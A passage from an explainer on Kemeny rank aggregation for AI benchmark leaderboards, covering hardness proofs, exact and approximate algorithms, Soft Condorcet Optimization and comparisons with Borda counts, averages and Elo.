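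Each edge of the graph then adds two models, *l* and *r*. The three tasks place them so that *l* adds *M* extra disagreements if both ends of the edge are on the right, and *r* adds *M* if both ends are on the left. An edge between the two sides adds no such penalty, so the order with the fewest disagreements gives a cut with the most crossing edges.

*M* has to be large for this to work. Reversing one more majority between two blocks adds *M*² disagreements, more than any gain on the edges could offset. The comparisons among the edge models add up to less than *M*, so they can't outweigh the difference made by a single edge. Peters sets *M* to 1000(*n* + 1)⁴ for a graph with *n* vertices.

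Peters had been asking language models to prove the five-task case for some time, with little success. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model running in a mode with many subagents, then found a proof after working on its own for 6 hours and 45 minutes. The proof was complicated, using the equivalent of 26 blocks per vertex, compared with six in the final version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped simplify it but made little progress on the three-task case. Starting from the five-task proof and Claude's notes, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a three-task proof in roughly four more hours. Peters simplified the result further with both models and wrote the paper. Peters and Claude models also formalised the reduction's correctness in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

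Madarasi proved the same result independently, also from maximum cut, and had nearly finished the manuscript when Peters's paper appeared. That construction uses twelve blocks per vertex and one extra model per edge. Adding two opposite tasks extends either proof to five tasks, so the list is now complete:

| Number of tasks | Finding a Kemeny ranking | First proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Easy | Immediate |
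| 3 or 5 | NP-hard | Peters and Madarasi, 2026 |
| 4, 6, 8 and so on | NP-hard | Dwork and colleagues, 2001 |
| 7, 9, 11 and so on | NP-hard | Bachmeier and colleagues, 2017 |

Madarasi shows that, with three tasks, minimising the sum of squared Kendall distances, which gives Kemeny's mean ranking, is also NP-hard, as is minimising the largest distance to any one task's ranking. The same goes for finding the most likely true order under the Mallows model.

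### Checking a published leaderboard

*Kemeny Consensus Complexity* shows that checking whether a given order is a Kemeny ranking is *coNP-complete*, which means that it is as hard as any problem where a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. Here, that proof is a better order, whose total anyone can compute from the pairwise counts. There may be no short proof that an order is optimal. Madarasi extends the coNP-completeness result to three tasks, and to checking whether an order is the only optimum.

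So a leaderboard should publish its pairwise counts, because then a reader who finds a better order can prove the published one wrong. Sometimes the publisher can also prove that the published order is optimal. In the earlier eleven-task example, the order B-C-D-A reverses only A's win over B, which has a margin of 5, and all other margins are 3. Every order has to reverse at least one majority in the cycle A-B-C-A and at least one in the cycle A-B-D-A. We can divide A's margin over B between the two cycles, 3 for the first and 2 for the second. The margins that any order reverses then total at least 3 + 2 = 5, so no order can do better than B-C-D-A. Such a proof is easy to check, but on some benchmarks the bound is lower than the best order's total, so it doesn't prove that order optimal.

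A developer is more likely to ask whether a particular model can come first. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* gives an example with three tasks that rank four models A-B-C-D, C-A-D-B and B-C-D-A. The Kemeny rankings are A-B-C-D, B-C-A-D and C-A-B-D, each with 6 disagreements, so A, B and C can each come first, and D is always last.

Deciding whether a model can come first appears to be even harder than an NP-complete problem. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel showed in 2005 that the question is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly if it may ask many NP questions at once. Madarasi proves this for three tasks. The same holds for whether a model must come first, and for whether one model can or must rank above another. A leaderboard with an exact Kemeny solver can answer the question for one model with two hard searches, one for the smallest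 total over all orders and one for the smallest total over orders that put the model first. The model can come first if the two totals are equal, and the developer of a second-place model could reasonably ask for this check.

This hardness does little to stop someone from gaming a leaderboard. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* shows that someone who can add a fixed number of tasks and wants the order X should make every added task rank the models in that order. For any rival order Y, a new task can improve X's total relative to Y's by at most the Kendall distance between X and Y, and a task with ranking X achieves that maximum. Working out in advance whether this will be enough can be hard, but the strategy requires no computation.

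Choosing which tasks to remove is less obvious. Suppose three tasks rank the models A-B-C, one ranks them A-C-B and one ranks them C-B-A, and someone wants A-C-B to be a Kemeny ranking. Deleting one of the A-B-C tasks works, because B and C then tie and A-C-B becomes one of two Kemeny rankings. Deleting the C-B-A task doesn't work, even though it is the furthest from the desired order, because B still beats C by three tasks to one.

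### Why real benchmarks can still be easy

NP-hardness means that no known method is fast on every possible benchmark as the number of models grows, but a particular benchmark may still be quick to rank. With only ten models, for example, trying every order is quick no matter how many tasks there are, because the tasks affect the ranking only through the pairwise counts.

The benchmarks in the proofs are also very different from real ones. With Peters's value of *M*, the smallest graph with an edge that the reduction accepts has seven vertices, and the reduction turns it into a benchmark with about 172 million models. Smaller hard cases may well exist, since Peters chose *M* to keep the proof simple.

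Cycles make a benchmark hard to rank exactly under Kemeny's rule. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, splits any table of margins into two parts. In the first, each model has a strength score and every margin is the difference between two scores. The second consists of cycles of margins. In the nine-task profile from Zhang and Hardt, the margins are 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 1 for C over A. The first part puts A and B level, each 2 ahead of C, which is the Borda result. The second is a cycle with a margin of 3 at every step. When there is no cyclic part, Kemeny's rule and the Borda count always agree, so sorting by Borda score is enough. When there is a cyclic part, the majorities can still form a single order if the differences in strength are large enough, and the Kemeny ranking then follows that order.

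Cycles often involve only some of the models. On AgentBench, the top six of the 25 models each beat every model below them, so their places are settled. Only the other 19 need ordering, which cuts the number of possible orders from about 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10¹⁷. The number falls further if those 19 can be split into groups so that every model in a higher group beats every model in a lower one.

Direct evidence on how often real evaluations are easy is encouraging but comes mostly from small examples. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) compared four language models under 45 ways of scoring the same financial-text benchmark, treating each scoring method as a voter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other three by majority, and there were no cycles. But four models have only 24 possible orders, so this ranking would have been easy to compute even with cycles. Gordienko and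 colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU, and in 1,426 of them the metrics' rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. None of these combinations had more than nine models, so the results are some evidence of how often metrics conflict but little evidence about computing time.

Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms for Kemeny's rule. They found that practical problems fall into three regimes, in which the rankings show strong, weak or no consensus, and they proposed a fast test to identify a problem's regime. For a leaderboard, running such a test seems more useful than knowing that the worst case is NP-hard.

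An exact Kemeny ranking is most likely to be hard to compute for a long leaderboard with few tasks and many models of nearly equal ability. Narrow majorities between such models are close to random, so they can easily form one large group of overlapping cycles that doesn't split into smaller groups. BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks, probably has large groups like this below its clear winner. An exact ranking of all its models may be infeasible to compute, although much of the difficulty would come from ordering models that the tasks barely distinguish.

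## How are Kemeny rankings computed or approximated in practice?

We can first split the leaderboard into smaller problems. In the graph of majorities, where each arrow runs from winner to loser, we put two models in the same group if we can get from each to the other by following arrows. Arrows between groups can't form a cycle, so we can stack the groups with no arrow pointing up the list. If we then find the best order within each group, the stacked groups form a Kemeny ranking of the whole leaderboard. The earlier argument for a group that beats all other models applies here too, since moving a group above models that never beat it can't add disagreements.

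If no pair ties, the number of opponents each model beats shows where the groups end. When the *n* models are sorted by that number, a group ends at place *k* exactly when the top *k* models have the most wins possible, which is *k*(*k* − 1)/2 against each other plus *k*(*n* − *k*) against the rest. For example, if five models beat 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 opponents, the top model has all 4 possible wins and the top four have all 10, but the top two have only 6 of 7 and the top three have 8 of 9. The groups therefore contain one, three and one models, which leaves 6 orders to compare instead of 120.

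### Dynamic programming

For a group of up to about 30 models, we can build the best order from the best orders of its subsets. If A-B-C-D is a best order of four models, then B-C-D must be a best order of the last three, since a better order of those three would also improve the whole. De and colleagues use this fact to fill a table with one entry for each subset *S* of the models:

best(*S*) = the minimum, over every model *a* in *S*, of best(*S* without *a*) + the sum of N(*b*, *a*) over the other models *b* in *S*

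Here *a* is the model placed first, and N(*b*, *a*) is the number of tasks that rank *b* above *a*. In the nine-task profile from Zhang and Hardt, the lowest possible number of contradicted comparisons is 3 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 4 for C and A. With all three models, putting A first contradicts 3 + 5 = 8 comparisons, and the best order of B and C adds 2, for a total of 10. Putting B first gives 8 + 4 = 12, and putting C first gives 11 + 3 = 14. A-B-C therefore has the lowest total, as it did when we checked all six orders.

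With *n* models, the table has 2ⁿ entries, and filling it takes about *n*(*n* − 1) × 2ⁿ⁻² additions. These are the costs for the three task-level benchmarks that Colombo and colleagues studied, assuming a billion additions per second:

| Benchmark | Models | Possible orders | Subsets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTREME | 15 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 32,768 | 2 milliseconds |
| SuperGLUE | 24 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 16.8 million | 2 seconds |
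| GLUE | 105 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶⁸ | 4.1 × 10³¹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ years |

Memory usually runs out before time does, since 30 models already need over a billion table entries. Bredereck (2010), in *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores*, solved real problems with up to 30 candidates and found that the number of votes did not noticeably affect the running time. Splitting the leaderboard first greatly reduces the number of entries. On AgentBench, the top six of 25 models have settled places, so the other 19 need only 524,288 entries.

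### The integer program

An integer program is a minimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For Kemeny's rule, there is a variable *x*(*a*, *b*) for each pair of models, equal to 1 if *a* ranks above *b* and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimises the total of

N(*a*, *b*) × *x*(*b*, *a*) + N(*b*, *a*) × *x*(*a*, *b*)

over all pairs, subject to two kinds of constraint:

- *x*(*a*, *b*) + *x*(*b*, *a*) = 1 for every pair, so one of the two models is above the other.
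- *x*(*a*, *b*) + *x*(*b*, *c*) + *x*(*c*, *a*) ≥ 1 for every three models. If all three variables were 0, *b* would be above *a*, *c* above *b* and *a* above *c*, which no order allows.

Each set of three models needs the second constraint twice, once for each direction of the loop. Longer loops need no separate constraint because they contain a loop of three. A leaderboard with 105 models has 5,460 pairs and 374,920 loop constraints. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2022) ranks anomaly detectors with metrics as the voters, and its version of the program uses margins instead of counts. The margin form of the cost implies that the best order is the same either way.

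Solvers usually start by letting the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. The minimum of this relaxed problem is a lower bound on the best order's total. If all its variables come out as 0 or 1, they describe a Kemeny ranking. If not, the solver picks a fractional variable and tries it as 0 and as 1, dropping any case whose lower bound is at least the total of an order it has already found. When no cases remain, it has proved that no order is better than the best one it found. The earlier proof for the eleven-task example, which divided A's margin over B between two cycles, used the same kind of lower bound.

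Computing Kemeny rankings exactly works far better in practice than the worst-case theory suggests. Ali and Meila (2011) ran the commercial solver CPLEX on 49 data sets and found the optimum for all of them. In 37 of these, four search engines each ranked about 300 web pages, and the linear programming relaxation alone gave the optimal Kemeny score.

Jin, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Foundation Models for Consensus Rank Aggregation*, used another solver, Gurobi, to combine eight rankings of 100 items. It averaged about 45 seconds per problem when the rankings were random, 17 seconds when some were copies of each other, and 9 seconds when all eight were small variations on one ranking. These averages are the paper's total times divided by the number of problems.

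GLUE, with 105 models and 9 tasks, is almost the same size, and its tasks presumably agree much more than random rankings do. Colombo and colleagues used the Borda count because exact Kemeny rankings are NP-hard to compute, but a solver could probably have ranked all three of their task-level benchmarks exactly. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot et al.) also calls the exact rule impractical for more than 20 agents, but the solver results suggest that the practical limit is at least several hundred. But BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models, would need about 10 million variables and 30 billion loop constraints.

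The program can also enforce a leaderboard's rules, such as keeping a full model above its compressed version, by fixing the variable for that pair. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) develops approximations with proven guarantees for this constrained problem when it is too large to solve exactly.

### Branch and bound

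Another exact method builds the order from the top down. At each step, it adds the disagreements caused by the models already placed to the minority counts of all pairs not yet ordered, which are the fewest disagreements those pairs can cause. If the sum is at least as high as the total of a known order, the method discards every order that starts this way.

Suppose we know that A-B-C has 10 disagreements in the nine-task profile. Any order with C first has at least 11, so we can drop both such orders without deciding how to order A and B. Putting B first causes 8 disagreements, and ordering A and C adds at least 4, so we can drop those two orders too. Only the orders with A first remain.

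In the worst case, the search still visits every order. According to Ali and Meila, when the rankings agree strongly, the number of partial orders the search examines grows only with the square of the number of items. They also tested a limited-memory version that keeps only the most promising partial orders. It is fast and has a predictable running time, but it no longer guarantees the optimum.

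### Algorithms for rankings that are close together

Some exact algorithms run in time that depends mainly on how much the input rankings disagree. Nadja Betzler and colleagues showed that a Kemeny ranking puts every model within *d* places of its average position, where *d* is the average Kendall distance between pairs of input rankings. At most 4*d* models could therefore take any given place, and a dynamic program only has to consider those.

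Bredereck improved an algorithm so that its running time grows roughly as 1.5079^*k* instead of 1.53^*k*, where *k* is the total disagreement of the Kemeny ranking.

These results matter more for theory than for leaderboards. With 100 models, *d* can be as high as 4,950, but the limit of 4*d* excludes anything only if *d* is below 25. The most similar rankings that Jin and colleagues tested were on average 732 disagreements from their best order, so with eight rankings, *k* is about 5,850 and 1.5079^*k* has more than a thousand digits. Gurobi still solved each of these problems in 9 seconds.

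### Approximations and their guarantees

When an exact ranking isn't feasible, several methods guarantee an approximation factor. A factor of 2 means the ranking never has more than twice the smallest possible number of disagreements.

The simplest approximation is the task ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to the others. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two task rankings is at most the sum of their distances to a Kemeny ranking. Averaging this over all pairs of *m* tasks shows that the chosen ranking's total distance is at most 2 − 2/*m* times the minimum, which is 1.78 times for nine tasks. The order with the smallest total footrule distance has a total Kendall distance at most twice the minimum, because the footrule distance between two rankings is always between one and two times their Kendall distance.

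The Borda count has a weaker guarantee. Colombo and colleagues cite a proof by Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra that its ranking has at most 5 times as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking. In the earlier example of a failed grader, A is first among 20 models on nine tasks and last on the tenth. If the other 19 models are in the same order on every task, the Kemeny ranking puts A first, with 19 disagreements. The Borda count puts B first and ties A for second with the model after B. Its ranking has 27 or 35 disagreements, depending on how we break the tie, which is 42% or 84% more than the Kemeny ranking.

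*Pivoting* works like the sorting algorithm quicksort. It picks a model at random, puts the models that beat it by majority above it and the rest below, and does the same within each part. In the nine-task profile, pivoting on B gives A-B-C, the Kemeny ranking. Pivoting on A gives C-A-B, with 14 disagreements, and pivoting on C gives B-C-A, with 12. The average number of disagreements is 12, or 1.2 times the minimum. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman proved that this average is never more than twice the minimum. Bredereck reports that a randomised algorithm improves the bound to 11/7, about 1.57, and that Anke van Zuylen and colleagues reached 8/5 without randomness.

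In 2007, Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy gave a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*. For any approximation factor above 1, such as 1.01, it provides an algorithm that achieves that factor in polynomial time, though according to Bredereck it is not fast in practice.

These guarantees are of limited use for judging a leaderboard, because an order within a factor of 2 of the optimum can be no better than a random one. In the random data of Jin and colleagues, the optimal order averages 1,858 disagreements with each input ranking, while a random order would average 2,475, only 1.33 times as many.

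Local search usually does much better. It starts from any order and moves one model at a time to whichever place gives the fewest disagreements, until no move helps. It can stop before reaching the Kemeny ranking. In the eleven-task example, the Borda order C-B-A-D has 34 disagreements. Moving C below B reduces this to 31, and moving B below A then gives C-A-B-D, with 29. No single move improves that order, but the Kemeny ranking, B-C-D-A, has 28. Running the search from several starting orders makes it less likely to miss the Kemeny ranking.

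### Is the Borda count a good stand-in?

Colombo and colleagues give several reasons for using the Borda count instead of Kemeny's rule, including that Ali and Meila found it accurate and ten times faster than other approximations. The experiments support the claim about speed. In the hardest data with 50 items, every method with fewer disagreements than the Borda count took more than ten times as long.

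The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. Ali and Meila used web searches, ski races, random rankings, and rankings generated from statistical models. They write that the Borda count was never more than 2.5% above the optimal total. But they conclude that better methods can improve the total by up to 10 to 12% when there is some consensus but not much. I don't see how both figures can be right if they describe the same experiments.

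How closely the Borda count approximates the Kemeny ranking depends on which of Ali and Meila's three regimes the data fall into. When the rankings agree strongly, it is usually optimal or close to it. When they hardly agree at all, it is also close to optimal, because no order fits much better than another. It does worst in between, where rankings typically agree about the top and disagree lower down. Many AI benchmarks probably fall in this middle regime, since first place is often clear but the lower places aren't.

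Their fast test for the middle regime divides the Borda order's total by the sum of the minority counts, which is a lower bound on any order's total. If the ratio is close to 1, a better method can gain almost nothing. The ratio was below 1.02 on all their artificial data sets. In the eleven-task example it is 34/23, or about 1.48, so it's worth looking for a better order, though a high ratio doesn't guarantee that one exists. For example, if three tasks rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, all three models tie under the Borda count. Breaking the tie as A-B-C gives a ratio of 4/3, although this order is already optimal.

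A small excess in disagreements can also hide a large change in the ranking. Jin and colleagues ranked 100 countries by combining eight lists, such as GDP, population and a peace index. They compared five approximations with the exact result:

| Method | Disagreements above the minimum | Place of Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (Gurobi) | 0% | 1 |
| Kemeny Transformer, a neural network | 0.9% | 3 |
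| DECoR, an evolutionary search | 1.8% | 2 |
| Pivoting | 3.0% | 3 |
| Minimal regret, a greedy method | 3.4% | 10 |
| Markov chain | 4.2% | 8 |

None of the five put the right country first. The Borda count wasn't in this comparison, but there is no reason to expect a 2.5% excess to be harmless there either. Ali and Meila measured only the total disagreement, not how far each order was from the Kemeny ranking, because many of their data sets have several Kemeny rankings.

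Copeland's method, which ranks models by how many opponents they beat, seems a better fast substitute than the Borda count. In Ali and Meila's tests it always had fewer disagreements than Borda. It was slower, but the extra time doesn't matter for a leaderboard with a few hundred models. When the majorities contain no ties or cycles, its order is the Kemeny ranking. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) states this result for probability models of rankings.

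Local search is the natural choice if accuracy matters more. On the web searches, it came within 0.05% of the optimal total on average and was 100 to 1,000 times faster than the solver. About half of the runs reached the optimum. Ali and Meila suggest running it about five times from different starts, which would miss the optimum in only about one case in 32 if the runs were independent. They still recommend an exact solution when one is available, partly because it removes any suspicion about the choice of approximation. You might prefer the Borda count as a rule in its own right, but there is little reason to use it to approximate Kemeny's rule on a leaderboard of ordinary size.

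### Soft Condorcet Optimization

*Soft Condorcet Optimization* (SCO) searches over numerical ratings instead of orders. Lanctot and colleagues designed it for evaluation data with many missing comparisons and for ratings that change as new results arrive. Each model *a* gets a rating θ(*a*), between 0 and 100 in their experiments, and sorting the models by rating gives the leaderboard.

When a task ranks *a* above *b*, Kemeny's rule counts 1 if the leaderboard has *b* above *a* and 0 if it doesn't. This count jumps from 0 to 1 as the ratings cross, so it gives no hint of which small changes would help. SCO uses a smooth S-shaped curve instead, called a *sigmoid*:

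loss = 1 / (1 + exp((θ(*a*) − θ(*b*)) / τ))

The *temperature* τ controls how sharp the curve is. With τ = 1, the loss is 0.05 if *a* scores 3 points above *b*, 0.5 if their scores are equal, and 0.95 if *a* scores 3 points below. Summing the loss over all observed comparisons gives a smooth version of the summed Kendall distance.

SCO minimises this sum by *gradient descent*. At each step it takes a random batch of task rankings, calculates how a small change in each rating would affect the loss, and moves the ratings in the direction that lowers it. It then resets any rating outside the allowed range to the nearest limit.

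*Elo*, the chess rating system, fits the Bradley-Terry model. Its loss for a wrongly predicted result keeps growing with the gap in ratings, so one surprising win by a weak model over a strong one can move the ratings a lot. SCO's loss is at most 1 per comparison and nearly flat when two models are far apart, so an upset counts about as much as it does under Kemeny's rule, however surprising it is.

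All ratings start equal, so every comparison has the same effect in the first full step. Each rating moves in proportion to the model's wins minus its losses, which puts the models in Borda order. Later steps can change that order. On the benchmark with three A-B-C tasks and two B-C-A tasks, B rises fastest at first because it beats C on all five tasks. Once C is far behind, comparisons with C have almost no effect, and A's three-to-two win over B gradually lifts A to the top. Lanctot and colleagues ran this benchmark under other names. Gradient descent on the full data reached the Kemeny ranking in every setting they tried, after 28 to 4,661 steps depending on the step size and temperature.

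They also prove that a Condorcet winner, if one exists, has the highest allowed rating at the minimum of the loss. Apart from a constant, the loss is a sum over pairs of models, where the term for *a* and *b* is the margin of *a* over *b* times the sigmoid of θ(*b*) − θ(*a*). If *c* is the Condorcet winner, all its margins are positive, so raising θ(*c*) lowers every term that contains it and leaves the others unchanged. A rating of *c* below the maximum therefore can't be optimal. Other models may share the maximum rating, and the theorem doesn't cover the order of the rest.

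*Differential Voting* (2026) uses the same loss to train scoring functions on preference data. It shows that as the temperature approaches 0, the minimisers of the loss lead to a full Kemeny ranking, provided the scoring function can represent one. Separate ratings for each model meet this condition because they can represent any order.

Both results are about the lowest point of the loss, and gradient descent may not find it. The loss isn't *convex*, which means that it can have places where no small step helps although a lower point exists elsewhere. Lanctot and colleagues tried two alternatives:

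- *Sigmoidal programming* is a branch-and-bound method that guarantees a result within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. It can take exponential time, and it often failed numerically with five or more candidates.
- The *Fenchel-Young loss* adds random noise to the ratings, sorts them, and moves each rating according to how many places its model is from its position in the task ranking. This loss is convex, so gradient descent approaches its minimum. But it weights mistakes by the number of places, and it can put a model with a high win rate above the Condorcet winner.

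### How close SCO gets to the exact ranking

Lanctot and colleagues tested SCO on 12,680 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of elections, sports results and other rankings. Here are the results for gradient descent, with some sizes combined:

| Candidates | Profiles | Condorcet winner first, when there is one | Average normalised distance to the Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 126 | 100% | 0 |
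| 4 | 162 | 100% | 0.005 |
| 5 | 135 | 100% | 0.024 |
| 6 | 109 | 99% | 0.043 |
| 7 to 10 | 333 | 94% to 97% | 0.023 to 0.032 |
| 11 to 50 | 3,186 | 98% to 99% | Not measured |
| 51 to 100 | 567 | 92% | Not measured |
| 101 to 500 | 7,529 | 98% to 99% | Not measured |
| More than 500 | 533 | 56% | Not measured |

A distance of 0.043 with six candidates is less than one pair out of 15, and 0.023 with ten candidates is about one pair out of 45. This is good agreement, and the true distances may be smaller, because a profile can have several Kemeny rankings and SCO may have found a different one from the one used for comparison.

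This test is limited because it measures the distance only for the 865 profiles with up to ten candidates, which don't need an approximation. Dynamic programming solves a ten-candidate problem with about 23,000 additions, while SCO used 10,000 steps with 32 votes each, which is over 14 million comparisons if each vote ranks all ten. For larger profiles, we know only how often SCO put the Condorcet winner first, not how accurate the rest of the order is. The results are encouraging up to 500 candidates, but the drop to 56% above 500 suggests that gradient descent needs more steps or better settings at that size.

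The case for SCO is stronger when most comparisons are missing. Lanctot and colleagues simulated tournaments of four-player games among 20 agents of known skill. They drew players at random in some tournaments and matched players of similar skill in others, as gaming sites do. When at least 59% of the pairs had never met, SCO's rankings were the closest to the true ranking under both kinds of matching. Elo was about as good with random matching and worse with skill matching. With more data and skill matching, SCO performed similarly to *ranked pairs*, a voting rule that accepts majorities from the largest margin down and skips any that would complete a cycle. The Borda count was among the worst methods because it favours agents that appear in more games.

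The largest test in "Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents" used 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, played by 52,958 people. Fewer than 0.05% of the pairs of players had ever met, so an exact ranking was not feasible. The paper fitted ratings to 28,049 games and used them to predict the order of finish in the other 3,000. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so random guessing would get 10.5 wrong on average. Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) got 8.10 wrong with the sigmoid loss and 8.05 with the Fenchel-Young loss, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland's method.

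SCO predicted about 61% of the pairs correctly, against 60% for Elo. The true advantage may be smaller, because the published figures come from the point in training where SCO's error on the test games was lowest. The error rose with further training, and nobody could have picked that point without seeing the test results.

### Choosing which evaluations to run

Every score costs money, so Lanctot and colleagues ask in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* how quickly a ranking method can find the right order. In each round, the method picks a task and two agents, receives one noisy score for each agent, and updates its ranking. A method does well if its error stays low throughout the 10,000 rounds, not only at the end.

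For the synthetic tests, they drew a true order of 8 agents and generated 50 task rankings from a Mallows model, with low or high variation between tasks. They also used published scores of 8 agents on 57 Atari games. The table shows the average error when the goal is mainly to find the top three agents:

| Method | Synthetic, low variation | Synthetic, high variation | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
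| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| SCO | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| KemenyEl, which estimates the Kemeny ranking from sampled pairs | 0.017 | 0.072 | 0.027 |

On the synthetic data, SCO was slightly behind Elo, and simple averaging beat both. This isn't surprising, because all the synthetic scores range from 0 to 100, so averaging has no scale problem. On Atari, averaging did very badly even though Lanctot and colleagues had rescaled each game's scores. SCO's error there was about 40% lower than Elo's.

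The Atari result is weak evidence that SCO ranks the agents more correctly than Elo. Nobody knows the agents' true order, so Lanctot and colleagues treated the exact Kemeny ranking across the 57 games as the true one. SCO is designed to approximate that ranking and Elo isn't, so the test favours SCO. The result does show that SCO finds the Kemeny ranking quickly from noisy scores.

They defend the choice by checking how often the Kemeny ranking recovers a known true order. It did so in all 1,000 synthetic problems with low variation. With high variation, the true order had the same total as the Kemeny ranking in 822 of 1,000 problems, and the average normalised distance between the two was 0.005. But these problems came from a Mallows model, for which Kemeny's rule gives the most likely order by construction.

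### The Kemeny Transformer

Jin and colleagues trained a neural network, the *Kemeny Transformer*, to produce near-optimal orders directly. It is a small version of the architecture behind language models. For each item, it takes as input a list of the item's ranks, divided by the number of items. It then builds the order from the top, choosing one item at a time.

The network is trained with reinforcement learning because there is no large collection of solved problems to learn from. For each random problem, it samples an order, and an earlier copy of the network produces another by always taking its most likely choice. Training makes the sampled order's choices more likely if that order has fewer disagreements than the other, and less likely if it has more. The current network replaces the earlier copy whenever it is clearly better. Training used 128 million problems and took about 58 hours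 on two graphics cards.

They tested it on the same problems that they gave to Gurobi, with eight rankings of 100 items:

| Method | Random rankings | Some rankings repeated | Variations on one ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny Transformer | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| DECoR | 1.8% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Markov chain | 1.9% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Pivoting | 6.5% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

The figures are the excess over the optimal number of disagreements. The paper reports a gap of 17.71 for the Transformer on random rankings, but its own totals give 14.72, and the table uses the totals. The network processed 10,000 ranking problems in about 2 seconds. A version trained on problems with 90 to 110 items still outperformed the other approximations with 150 items, although Jin and colleagues didn't have time to compute exact rankings for that test.

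The comparison leaves out the Borda count, Copeland's method and local search. Local search is the most important omission, since it came within 0.05% of the optimum on Ali and Meila's web searches. Those data were different, so we can't say which method would do better, but an excess of 1 to 2% isn't obviously better than what simple methods already achieve.

A leaderboard that updates once a day gains little from saving 45 seconds. Speed matters more for checking how stable a ranking is, for example by resampling the test questions 10,000 times and ranking the models each time. At 45 seconds per ranking, this would take Gurobi 125 hours. The network could do it in seconds, but its errors would be mixed up with the instability we want to measure. On the country data, it put Germany first instead of Switzerland without any change in the input. Local search that starts from the exact ranking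 of the original data is probably safer for this purpose.

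## Does it rank models differently from averages, Borda counts and Elo?

In most published comparisons on real benchmarks, Kemeny aggregation puts the same model first as nearly every other ranking rule, but models lower on the list move by several places. The largest moves mostly involve models that win some tasks outright and do badly on others.

### Two defensible winners

Lanctot and colleagues show the difference with five tasks, two that rank the models A-B-C and three that rank them C-A-B. This is the earlier benchmark of three A-B-C tasks and two B-C-A tasks with the models renamed. C beats both A and B on three of the five tasks, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the Kemeny ranking is C-A-B.

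A has the better win rate, though. It wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, five against B and two against C, while C wins 6 of 10. (Lanctot and colleagues print 7/15 and 6/15 because they divide by all 15 comparisons in the data.) The Borda count therefore puts A first, and so does Elo. If we fit Elo ratings to all 15 comparisons at once, A ends up about 53 points above C, and B is far behind. The ratings imply these results:

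| Pair | Share of tasks won | Share that the Elo ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100% | 82% |
| C over B | 60% | 78% |
| C over A | 60% | 42% |

Elo gets the order of A and C wrong because it gives each model only one rating. A's rating has to fit both its perfect record against B and its narrow loss to C, and the best fit puts A above C.

Elo and the Borda count agree here because fitted Elo ratings always give the Borda order when every pair of models meets equally often. Fitting sets the ratings so that each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Of any two models, the higher-rated one has better expected results against every other opponent and is expected to beat the lower-rated one more often than it loses to it, so it must have more wins in total. Switching from a Borda count to Elo therefore never changes the order on a complete benchmark, but it can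 on sites like LMArena, where some pairs meet far more often than others.

There is a good case for C, which is the best model on three of the five tasks. Someone choosing between A and C for a task drawn from this set would do better with C. A's higher win rate comes entirely from its results against B, which nobody would pick because it is worse than A on every task.

The case for A is that it never does worse than second, while C is last on two tasks. A also beats B on five tasks and C beats B on only three, which is evidence that A is stronger than C if each model's ability is a single number. Under the noise model behind Kemeny's rule, as computed earlier, C is more likely to be the best model if a task orders a pair correctly more than about 59% of the time, and A is more likely otherwise.

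Average scores could put either A or C first, depending on the size of the gaps between their scores. They can't put B first, because A beats it on every task.

Kemeny's rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first. The Borda count may rank it lower, but never last. A Condorcet winner beats each opponent on more than half the tasks, so its mean win rate is above 50%, while the average mean win rate over all models is exactly 50%. Averaging scores, however, can rank a Condorcet winner last. If C scored close to zero on its two bad tasks, it could have the lowest average of the three models.

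### Borda counts and averages on language benchmarks

Colombo and colleagues used the Borda count instead of Kemeny's rule in all their experiments, so their results are evidence about Kemeny's rule only where the two methods agree.

They compared the Borda order with the order by mean score on three public leaderboards. The systems are from around 2019 to 2021, so the results are useful now only for what they tell us about the rules. The fifth column below converts each correlation into the approximate number of pairs that the two orders rank differently:

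| Benchmark | Systems | Tasks | Kendall correlation | Pairs in opposite order | Shared top three | Shared top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 105 | 9 | 0.92 | 218 of 5,460 | 3 | 8 |
| SuperGLUE | 24 | 10 | 0.91 | 12 of 276 | 3 | 9 |
| XTREME | 15 | 4 groups | 0.82 | 9 of 105 | 2 | 9 |

Ranking by mean and by Borda count gave the same first place on all three benchmarks. On GLUE the top four were also in the same order, and the largest move in the Borda top ten was by the system DIRL, from eleventh by mean to eighth by Borda count.

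The most visible change was on XTREME, where PolyGlot ranked third by mean but sixth by Borda count. The margins were small in both rankings. PolyGlot's mean of 80.6 matched the fourth-placed system's to one decimal place, and its 34 Borda points were one fewer than the fifth-placed system's. A tiny improvement on one task could have moved it up a place under the Borda count.

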